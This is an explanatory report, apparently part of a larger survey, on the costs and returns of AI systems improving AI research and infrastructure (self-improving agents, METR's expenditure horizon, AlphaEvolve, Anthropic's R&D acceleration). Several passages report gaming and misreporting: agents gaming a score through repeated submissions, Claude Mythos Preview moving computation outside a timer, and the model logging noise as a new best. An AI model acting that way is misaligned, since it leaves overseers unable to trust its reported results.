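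Many changes raise an agent's success rate without reducing the tokens it uses per attempt. For these changes, the useful measure is tokens per solved task. An agent that uses 1 million tokens per attempt and solves half its tasks uses 2 million per solved task. If an edit raises its use to 1.1 million tokens per attempt and its success rate to 60%, it uses about 1.83 million per solved task. If finding the edit took 10 million tokens, the savings would make up for that after 60 solved tasks, or about 100 attempts.

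### Counting the overhead

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured the overhead of self-improvement in agents that learn while they work. Each agent worked through a fixed sequence of tasks, and only its first result on each counted towards its accuracy. It could then use that result to update its notes, skills or scaffold for later tasks. The "RSI Tax" is the number of tokens used to produce and test updates, including updates that the agent rejects. It excludes tokens used to read stored notes during a task, which count towards the task itself.

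Zhang and colleagues ran six methods on two sequences of tasks with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. One sequence had 105 software tasks, 15 from each of seven projects, and the agents lost everything they had learned when they moved to the next project. The other had 89 unrelated command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark.

The simplest learning method is Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN). After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from recent failures and rewrites a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. It adopts the new note without testing it.

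| Method | What it updates | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Overhead as a share of task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | None |
| SRN | One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | Under 0.4% |
| ReasoningBank | Stored strategies | 53.6% | 1.00 billion | 5–7% |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold code | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 109–329% |
| RRSI | Scaffold code | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 126–347% |
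| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 144–393% |

SRN matched or beat the accuracy of Meta-Harness, RRSI and EvoSkill in all four combinations of model and task sequence, but the differences are small. SRN solved 225 of the 388 tasks and Meta-Harness solved 217, which is too close to show that a note works better than new scaffold code. The difference in token use is much clearer, since SRN used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average than those three methods.

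Verification made up 74.8% of the overhead for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. These methods test several candidates per update, and each test means running the agent on whole tasks again. With DeepSeek on the command-line tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, compared with 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves. ELITE avoids the verification overhead by merging changes without running any tasks.

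These tests also used only two or four recent tasks per update, whereas reliably detecting a gain of a few points takes hundreds or thousands. Meta-Harness replaced its scaffold only if a candidate scored strictly higher, so when the current scaffold already passed every test task, no candidate could replace it.

Much of the overhead also went to versions that no later task used. The share was 53% for Meta-Harness, 38% for EvoSkill and 24% for RRSI.

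Some of these methods were far from saving enough tokens to offset their overhead. With DeepSeek on the command-line tasks, Meta-Harness used about 16,000 fewer tokens per task than the static agent, but its overhead was 578 million tokens. At that rate, it would need about 36,000 tasks to break even on tokens alone. Meta-Harness also solved seven more tasks than the static agent, using about 82 million extra tokens for each. SRN solved eight more than the static agent, using about 3.6 million extra tokens for each.

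Longer use could change the result. A software project with only 15 tasks leaves few tasks to benefit from an update, while a company that searched once and then ran a million tasks would spread those 578 million tokens over them, at fewer than 600 per task. Token counts may also overstate the difference in cost, because about 98% of the overhead for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill was input, and providers often charge less for input they have already processed and stored.

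### When people become the better buy

Tokens can't be compared directly with a researcher's working hours, so METR converts both to dollars. In July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only on budgets below the horizon.

1. Choose a problem with a clear score, and a starting point that people have already worked hard to improve.
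2. Estimate how much further improvement people achieve per dollar.
3. Run the agent from the same starting point and record its progress as it spends money on model calls and experiments.
4. Find the budget at which the two curves cross.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

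To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 also estimated the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. METR raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records covered in the interviews. The adjusted estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure excludes spending on chips, which was only $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

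METR then started six models from record 78, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous access to 32 H100s. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. One human contributor, by contrast, told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

After the runs, METR retested every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. At the estimated human rate, spending $10,000 would have made training about 4% faster.

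The project's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's were good enough to merge. The best contributions included a faster data loader, which GPT-5.5 designed after measuring where each training step lost time. But the agents mostly adjusted settings, and some of their changes exploited the exact finishing rule. The maintainer said such adjustments were less useful for other models.

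The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently, but cheaper experiments would barely change the horizon. Opus 4.8 never found more than about a 1.5% improvement, which people could have achieved for about $3,750, so its horizon couldn't exceed that amount even if the agent were free. Lower costs would save money on the improvements it can find, but raising the horizon much further would require better ideas.

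### Why a second run does not double the gain

When an agent beats people on a small budget, running it again doesn't produce the same gain twice. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, while a person works more slowly but can climb higher. By the agent's second run, most of the low apples are gone. Two runs from the same starting point don't help much either, because they tend to pick the same apples.

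The newer models in METR's experiment gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 added about as much as going from $500 to $1,000, and another gain of that size required a further $2,000. A better model can restart progress if it finds kinds of improvement the earlier one missed.

Earlier work by other agents has the same effect. METR's review of the speedrun's history lists four records credited jointly to people and AI agents, all before record 78. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Later agents couldn't gain anything by finding that bug again, so METR's horizons are probably lower than they would have been on code that only people had optimised.

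Stopping before the horizon also saves more than spending up to it. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speedup for $500 and reaches 1.5% after spending a total of $3,000, while people charge $2,500 for each 1%. Stopping at $500 saves $2,000 over using people. Continuing to $3,000 saves only $750, because the last half point cost $2,500 and people would have provided it for $1,250. Money should go to the agent only while its next dollar buys more improvement than a dollar spent on people. METR calls the largest available saving the "human-relative expenditure saving".

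Neither measure covers people and agents working together, which is more common in practice. The horizon also stops being useful once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score instead.

### Newer models on the speedrun

METR's runs did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared these and other models in 153 runs, using a version of the contest that focuses on the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training.

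The best run with Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, compared with 53.6% for Opus 5, 39.4% for Opus 4.8, 35.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's returns still diminished. It closed about 41% of the gap in the first day, then took nearly eight more days to close the next 41 points.

These shares measure distance from a record, not the cost of reaching it, so they don't give an expenditure horizon. But they suggest that METR's figures of $3,300 and below are already too low for the best current models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills used for AI research and that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

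### What $18,000 bought at Anthropic

The Anthropic project that cost about $18,000 had a much better return. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents research how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model had to learn which of two chat replies people prefer, using only the weak model's unreliable labels.

The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

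share recovered = (new model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days. At $150 an hour, two people working eight-hour days for seven days would cost $16,800 before compute, so the two efforts cost roughly the same.

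The comparison leaves out some human work on the agents' side. People set up the problem and its scoring, and gave each agent a different research direction. Agents without those directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the model on its own predictions, and made slower progress. Running nine copies of one model therefore doesn't produce nine independent sets of ideas.

The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and sometimes used this to game the score. The 97% therefore probably includes some overfitting. But the best method carried over to mathematics and coding data, which is evidence that much of the gain was real.

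The starting point probably explains much of the contrast with NanoGPT. Published methods left 77% of Anthropic's gap open, while the NanoGPT code had already been improved 77 times. Speedups also became more expensive for human contributors. Each 1% cost about $200 in the contest's early months, when they were mostly importing known techniques, and about $2,500 later. Agents also do far better on code that hasn't been optimised. Anthropic gives each new Claude model unoptimised code for training a small model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup.

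The size of a gain matters as well as its novelty, because a large gain takes fewer runs to verify than a small one. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, but confirming a 0.5% gain requires many repeated runs on eight chips. Experiments in Anthropic's project took up to two hours each, but the difference between 23% and 97% was far larger than the noise.

The gain was much less valuable for larger models. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' leading methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap on small models, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It added only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method relied on the strong model's preferences between replies, which were too weak on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences might have helped.

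A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had better results. It used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average.

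An agent in this project cost about $4 an hour in model calls, compared with $150 for a researcher. Even if all five agents on a problem ran for 6.4 hours, they would cost only about $130 in model calls, plus chip time. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

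Anthropic also let Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So agents can find useful methods at production scale if they experiment at that scale. But each experiment then uses far more compute than one on a small model.

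### Are agents becoming more expensive relative to people?

All these comparisons would become less favorable to agents if their costs grew faster than their abilities. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this might be happening. He calculated an hourly rate for each model by taking METR's figure for its time horizon at a 50% success rate and dividing the cost of reaching that horizon by its length in human working hours.

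Hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as the human engineers in METR's data. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. If this pattern continued, the newest models would be able to do longer tasks well before it made economic sense to use them for those tasks. Ord warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of an older, particularly expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

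A later reply used METR's records of individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. Successful attempts at tasks near each model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this share had not risen across generations of frontier models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

The two sides disagree mainly because they calculate the hourly cost differently. Ord divided the budget per task that a model needs to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon. The budget has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks the model can solve, because these successes also raise the horizon. Those tasks are longer than the horizon itself, so the hourly rate looks high. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method required a budget of more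 than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

The reply better estimates what a typical success costs, but it is also biased. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, and the 3% figure leaves out failed attempts. Including those attempts raised the ratio noticeably for some reasoning models but still didn't produce an upward trend.

The price per attempt also excludes the cost of checking the result. Suppose a person would charge $240 for a two-hour task, while an agent's attempt costs about $7, or 3% of that, and succeeds half the time. If a test program can check the result for free and repeated attempts are independent, each success costs about $14. If a person has to spend half an hour checking each attempt, at a cost of $60 per check, each success costs about $134, or 56% of the human price.

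Research also requires experiments, and neither side of the dispute counted their cost. If experiments make up 80% of a run's cost, making model calls free would cut the total by only a fifth.

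## Systems in use that tune code, chips and data centres

Searching for faster code is most worthwhile for software that runs all day on thousands of chips, because the effort of the search is spread over so much use. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all report that their models have improved the software or hardware that the models run on or otherwise depend on. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which mostly publish their successes.

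Usually the AI system writes a rule or some code, people approve it, and ordinary software then applies it. Less often, a model allocates compute while the system is running.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented system is AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind. A person supplies a working program, marks the blocks that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores each new version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The agent then repeatedly produces new versions for the function to score.

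1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, which favours strong programs but also keeps varied ones.

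The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a more capable one for occasional better ideas. In tests on two mathematical problems, results were worse when every edit started from the original program instead of building on earlier versions.

Evaluating one candidate program can take about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run shorter tests first. If it generates 1,000 candidates and a one-hour test eliminates 90% of them, evaluating them takes 11,000 hours of computing instead of 100,000.

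Both AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive of earlier programs, but AlphaEvolve edits other programs rather than its own search code. Its model can, however, revise the instructions in its own prompts.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Borg, the program that manages Google's data centres, assigns each job to a machine. A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, and nothing can then use those processors. Google used AlphaEvolve to look for a better way of ranking the machines that could take a job. The rule it found is very short:

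score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 2.5 cores and 40 GB free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. The job goes to A, which has the higher score and will still have room for another job of the same size. On B, the job would leave half a core and 32 GB of memory that few other jobs could use.

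AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator based on past workloads. Google then tested it on recent workloads not used in the search and introduced it in all its data centres. Later measurements confirmed the simulation, showing that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same figure and adds that the rule had been in use for more than a year.

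Borg applies the formula, so AlphaEvolve makes no live decisions. Google chose the formula over a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers can read and debug it. The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it.

### Why a 23% speedup saved 1%

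AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the design of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the rule on the other half. The rule changes how the chip divides the work but not the mathematical operation the kernel performs.

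The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that Google's experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The overall saving is so much smaller because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the run. Amdahl's law describes the relationship:

time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

where p is the kernel's share of the original running time and s is how many times faster it becomes. With s = 1.23, the kernel saves 18.7% of its own time. For this to equal 1% of the whole run, p must have been about 5.3%. Doubling the kernel's speed would therefore have saved about 2.7% of the run, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5.3%. A second 23% speedup of the same kernel would save about 0.8%, because the kernel now makes up a smaller share of the run.

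Even a 1% saving can justify a long search. If AlphaEvolve tested 5,000 candidates at 10 chip-hours each, the search would use 50,000 chip-hours, which a 1% saving would recover after 5 million chip-hours of training. AlphaEvolve also saved staff time, since tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of "several months" of engineering according to the paper, or "weeks" according to the announcement.

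In this case a model improved the process that trains its successors, but the feedback is weak. Faster training lowers the cost of the next Gemini but makes it more capable only if Google uses the saved compute well.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code for training a small model, and it reports much larger speedups. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the same correctness checks. The figures for the three most recent models in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

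| Who optimised the code | Average speedup | Share of the original running time left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 3× | 33% |
| A skilled person, in four to eight hours | 4× | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 2.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52× | 1.9% |

Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers the comparison between models more informative. A person given more than eight hours might get well beyond 4×, so the human figure is not an upper limit.

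The later gains are also large as multiples but save little additional time. Going from a 3× to a 16.5× speedup removes 27% of the original running time, while going from 34× to 52× removes only 1%. But on a fixed budget, the last step allows about one and a half times as many runs.

Mythos Preview cheated in some attempts. It found a function outside the timed section of the program and moved the computation there, so the timer covered little more than looking up the result. Anthropic excluded attempts that broke the rules, and people checked all the top-scoring ones.

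The system card also describes a case from everyday use in which the same model counted noise as progress. After finishing an optimisation job, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. The apparent 1.4% gain was entirely noise, yet it is larger than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training.

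Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun. That result is probably a better guide than Anthropic's test to the gains possible on production code, which has usually been tuned for years.

### AlphaEvolve's later uses

A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of Google's infrastructure. AlphaEvolve had refined the rules that Spanner, one of Google's databases, uses to reorganise stored data. Spanner writes more data to storage than users ask it to save, and the new rules cut the ratio between the two by 20%. AlphaEvolve's ideas for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, reduced the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%. In two days, it also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

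Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers write the evaluator and run it on their own machines, so they control the scoring. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports early results. The payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write and test kernels for the graphics chips in its Frontier supercomputer, and called the work a first step. At the software company JetBrains, engineers still choose the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release.

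Klarna's gain is far larger than the 1% on Gemini, probably because its pipeline had received much less tuning. Neither figure has been independently checked. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that all the performance figures in the July announcement come from Google or its customers. The approach works only when a program can score the result. The scoring has to cover every property that matters, or the search may produce fast code with subtle errors that the tests don't catch.

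It is also unclear how often AlphaEvolve fails on this kind of work. Novikov and colleagues report that they tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and that it beat the best known solution in about 20% of them. But for Google's infrastructure, they describe four projects, all successful.

### Chip design

Engineers can undo a scaffold edit in seconds, but they can't change a circuit once the chip is made. Designers therefore check every proposed change to a circuit thoroughly before manufacture, whether a person or an AI system proposed it.

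AlphaEvolve made its first contribution to a chip, a small one, by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, a processor designed for AI. Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But the standard design software that Google uses later in the process also found this simplification on its own, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

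By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design TPUs. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation. Google DeepMind gave no accompanying figure for the power or chip area saved.

OpenAI has made similar claims about its own chips. According to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its models had achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. A smaller component costs less to make or leaves room for others on the same chip. His statement doesn't give the size of the reductions or the number of components affected.

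In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) presented the first of these chips, Jalapeño, designed for running finished models. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the completed design goes to the manufacturer. OpenAI believes no advanced high-performance chip of this type has taken less time, and says its models sped up parts of the work. It also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers, so the models' share of the speedup is unknown.

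The chip was not yet in regular use. Samples in OpenAI's laboratory were running a version of GPT-5.3-Codex at the intended speed and power. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to use Jalapeño for customer queries later in the year.

### Models that help with their own training

AlphaEvolve works on one program at a time with a fixed score. Coding agents also help with the less clearly defined work of training and deploying a new model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls this coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself".

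OpenAI's staff used early versions of the model to help build later ones. Researchers used them to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns throughout it and propose fixes. Engineers used them to adapt the model's scaffold and to investigate why the system reused so little of its cached work, a fault that makes a model more expensive to run.

The model also helped to evaluate itself. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work it completed per turn than before, the model wrote simple text-matching rules to detect clarifying questions, progress and users' reactions, ran them over all the session logs and reported its conclusions. People can easily check such rules, but the model chose what to count, so anything it overlooked could affect the result.

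OpenAI doesn't say how much time this saved, or compare the training run with one that lacked the model's help. It also reports that the new model runs 25% faster for Codex users thanks to infrastructure improvements, but not whether the model contributed to them. The account supports RSI in the loose sense, since one version helped people build the next, but it doesn't show how much the help mattered.

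In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested settings one at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days. This is a single case that Anthropic chose, so it doesn't indicate how often Claude succeeds.

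### Live decisions about compute

In the Borg case, people could test the scheduling rule for as long as they liked before using it. Pebble, one of AlphaEvolve's cloud customers, was taking the same approach to choosing hardware settings. An Nvidia tool predicted how fast a hardware setup would run a model, but applied a correction factor of 0.8 to every workload. AlphaEvolve found formulas that reduced the prediction error by 56%, and Pebble planned to integrate them.

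GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have had a more direct role. OpenAI says the model helped during its own launch by "dynamically scaling GPU clusters" as traffic rose and fell. Ordinary software can do this with a fixed rule, such as adding machines whenever average load passes 70%. A language model could also consider factors the rule leaves out, such as a bug that is generating false traffic. OpenAI doesn't say what limits applied, or whether GPT-5.3-Codex changed the clusters itself or proposed changes for engineers to approve.

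Routing between models means choosing a model for each request as it arrives. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a trained router in ChatGPT sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI's staff chose the models and what the router was trained on, but nobody approved individual routing decisions.

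Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests are hard, and an answer costs 1 cent from the fast model and 10 cents from the reasoning model. Sending every request to the reasoning model costs $100, while perfect routing costs $37. If the router misjudges 10% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones, the bill rises to $40.60, and a company that watched only its compute bill would barely notice the errors. The more serious effect is that 30 hard requests go to the weaker model.

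Routers can also serve purposes other than saving compute, such as safety. OpenAI may automatically reroute requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 in real time when its systems detect a high risk of misuse for cyberattacks.

Some models also adjust their own reasoning effort. For example, Anthropic introduced a setting with Claude Opus 4.6 that lets the model decide when a request needs longer thought, while the developer chooses a general level of effort. The model makes these decisions live too, as it works on each answer.

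In September 2025, OpenAI published usage figures for an earlier coding model, GPT-5-Codex. On the 10% of staff requests that used the fewest tokens, the model used about 94% fewer tokens than GPT-5. On the 10% that used the most, it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. GPT-5-Codex therefore varied its effort much more than GPT-5 did. But OpenAI sorted the requests by tokens used, not by an independent measure of difficulty, so the figures don't show whether the extra effort went to the requests that needed it. This is a concern because models predicted their remaining resource use poorly in the budget experiments.

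## Whether AI development is speeding up: company records, staff surveys and an outside audit

Faster kernels and quicker repairs help an AI company, but they don't show how much faster its models are improving. Companies have started to publish broader figures on how much code AI writes, how productive their staff feel and how much research AI leads. These figures all describe the work that goes into a model, while METR also looked at the resulting models. After eleven weeks of work at Anthropic in 2026, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

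### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from a few percent before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records omit some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from automatic generators rather than people.

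The share of code Claude writes doesn't show whether engineers get more done. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and Claude now writes 80 of those 100, the share is 80% but output is unchanged. Anthropic reports that output has risen too, with the typical engineer merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of no growth. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

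Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved Anthropic four years of work only if someone would otherwise have done them.

Code quality also matters. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automated tests. Anthropic counts only merged code, which leaves out rejected drafts. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree. Human review has become a bottleneck, so some of the time saved on writing code is now spent waiting for review.

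### What eight times the code implies

METR's Kwa (2026) argued that if each line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, even this crude count implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This holds in all the standard economic models Kwa considered.

A textbook formula shows how such an inference can work:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

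Here *a* is the share of working time that coding took before researchers had agents. Under this formula, researchers do best to keep dividing their time as before, so 8 times the code multiplies their output by 8^a. Output doubles if coding took a third of their time, rises by a factor of 2.8 if it took half, and rises by a factor of 1.7 if it took a quarter.

The assumption about concise code matters just as much. If Claude needs two lines where a person needed one, the real increase in code is fourfold, and a researcher who spent a third of their time coding becomes 1.6 times as productive. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

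### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

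According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI help is worth as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent in meetings or thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely. Respondents may instead have been thinking mainly of the tasks for which Claude is most useful.

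By October, staff put their speedup from Anthropic's most capable internal model at about 12 times on average. They answered informal Slack polls by clicking on emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The earlier figure of 4 came from a different method and concerned a different model, so the rise to 12 doesn't show that productivity tripled. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

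Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly completes the task without needing correction. But another Claude model judges this, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that covers research as well as code. By this measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from below 1% in February.

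*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its own work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, then sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 kinds of task at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model then rated each kind from 0, no AI involvement, to 5, full autonomy. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration with AI or higher, but none was fully autonomous.

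The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude's role changed. If Claude had gradually taken on more of many tasks, they could all have crossed the line between "collaborates" and "leads" within a few months. Claude models also did the investigation and the rating, so they may share blind spots about their own contribution. Finally, the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much those tasks matter. Claude could lead a quarter of all research tasks while people still made every decision that determines how good the next model is.

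OpenAI also prioritizes this kind of automation. Its researcher Noam Brown reportedly said that AI's ability to do AI research matters more to the company than making models that sell, according to a post that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). This shows OpenAI's goal, but not how much its research has sped up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

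METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly examines the rate of progress. Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews. The team also examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR neither requested nor received access to those models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

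METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic could refuse data requests. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. The figures on that division in Anthropic's September release, which cover one week in July, therefore remain unverified.

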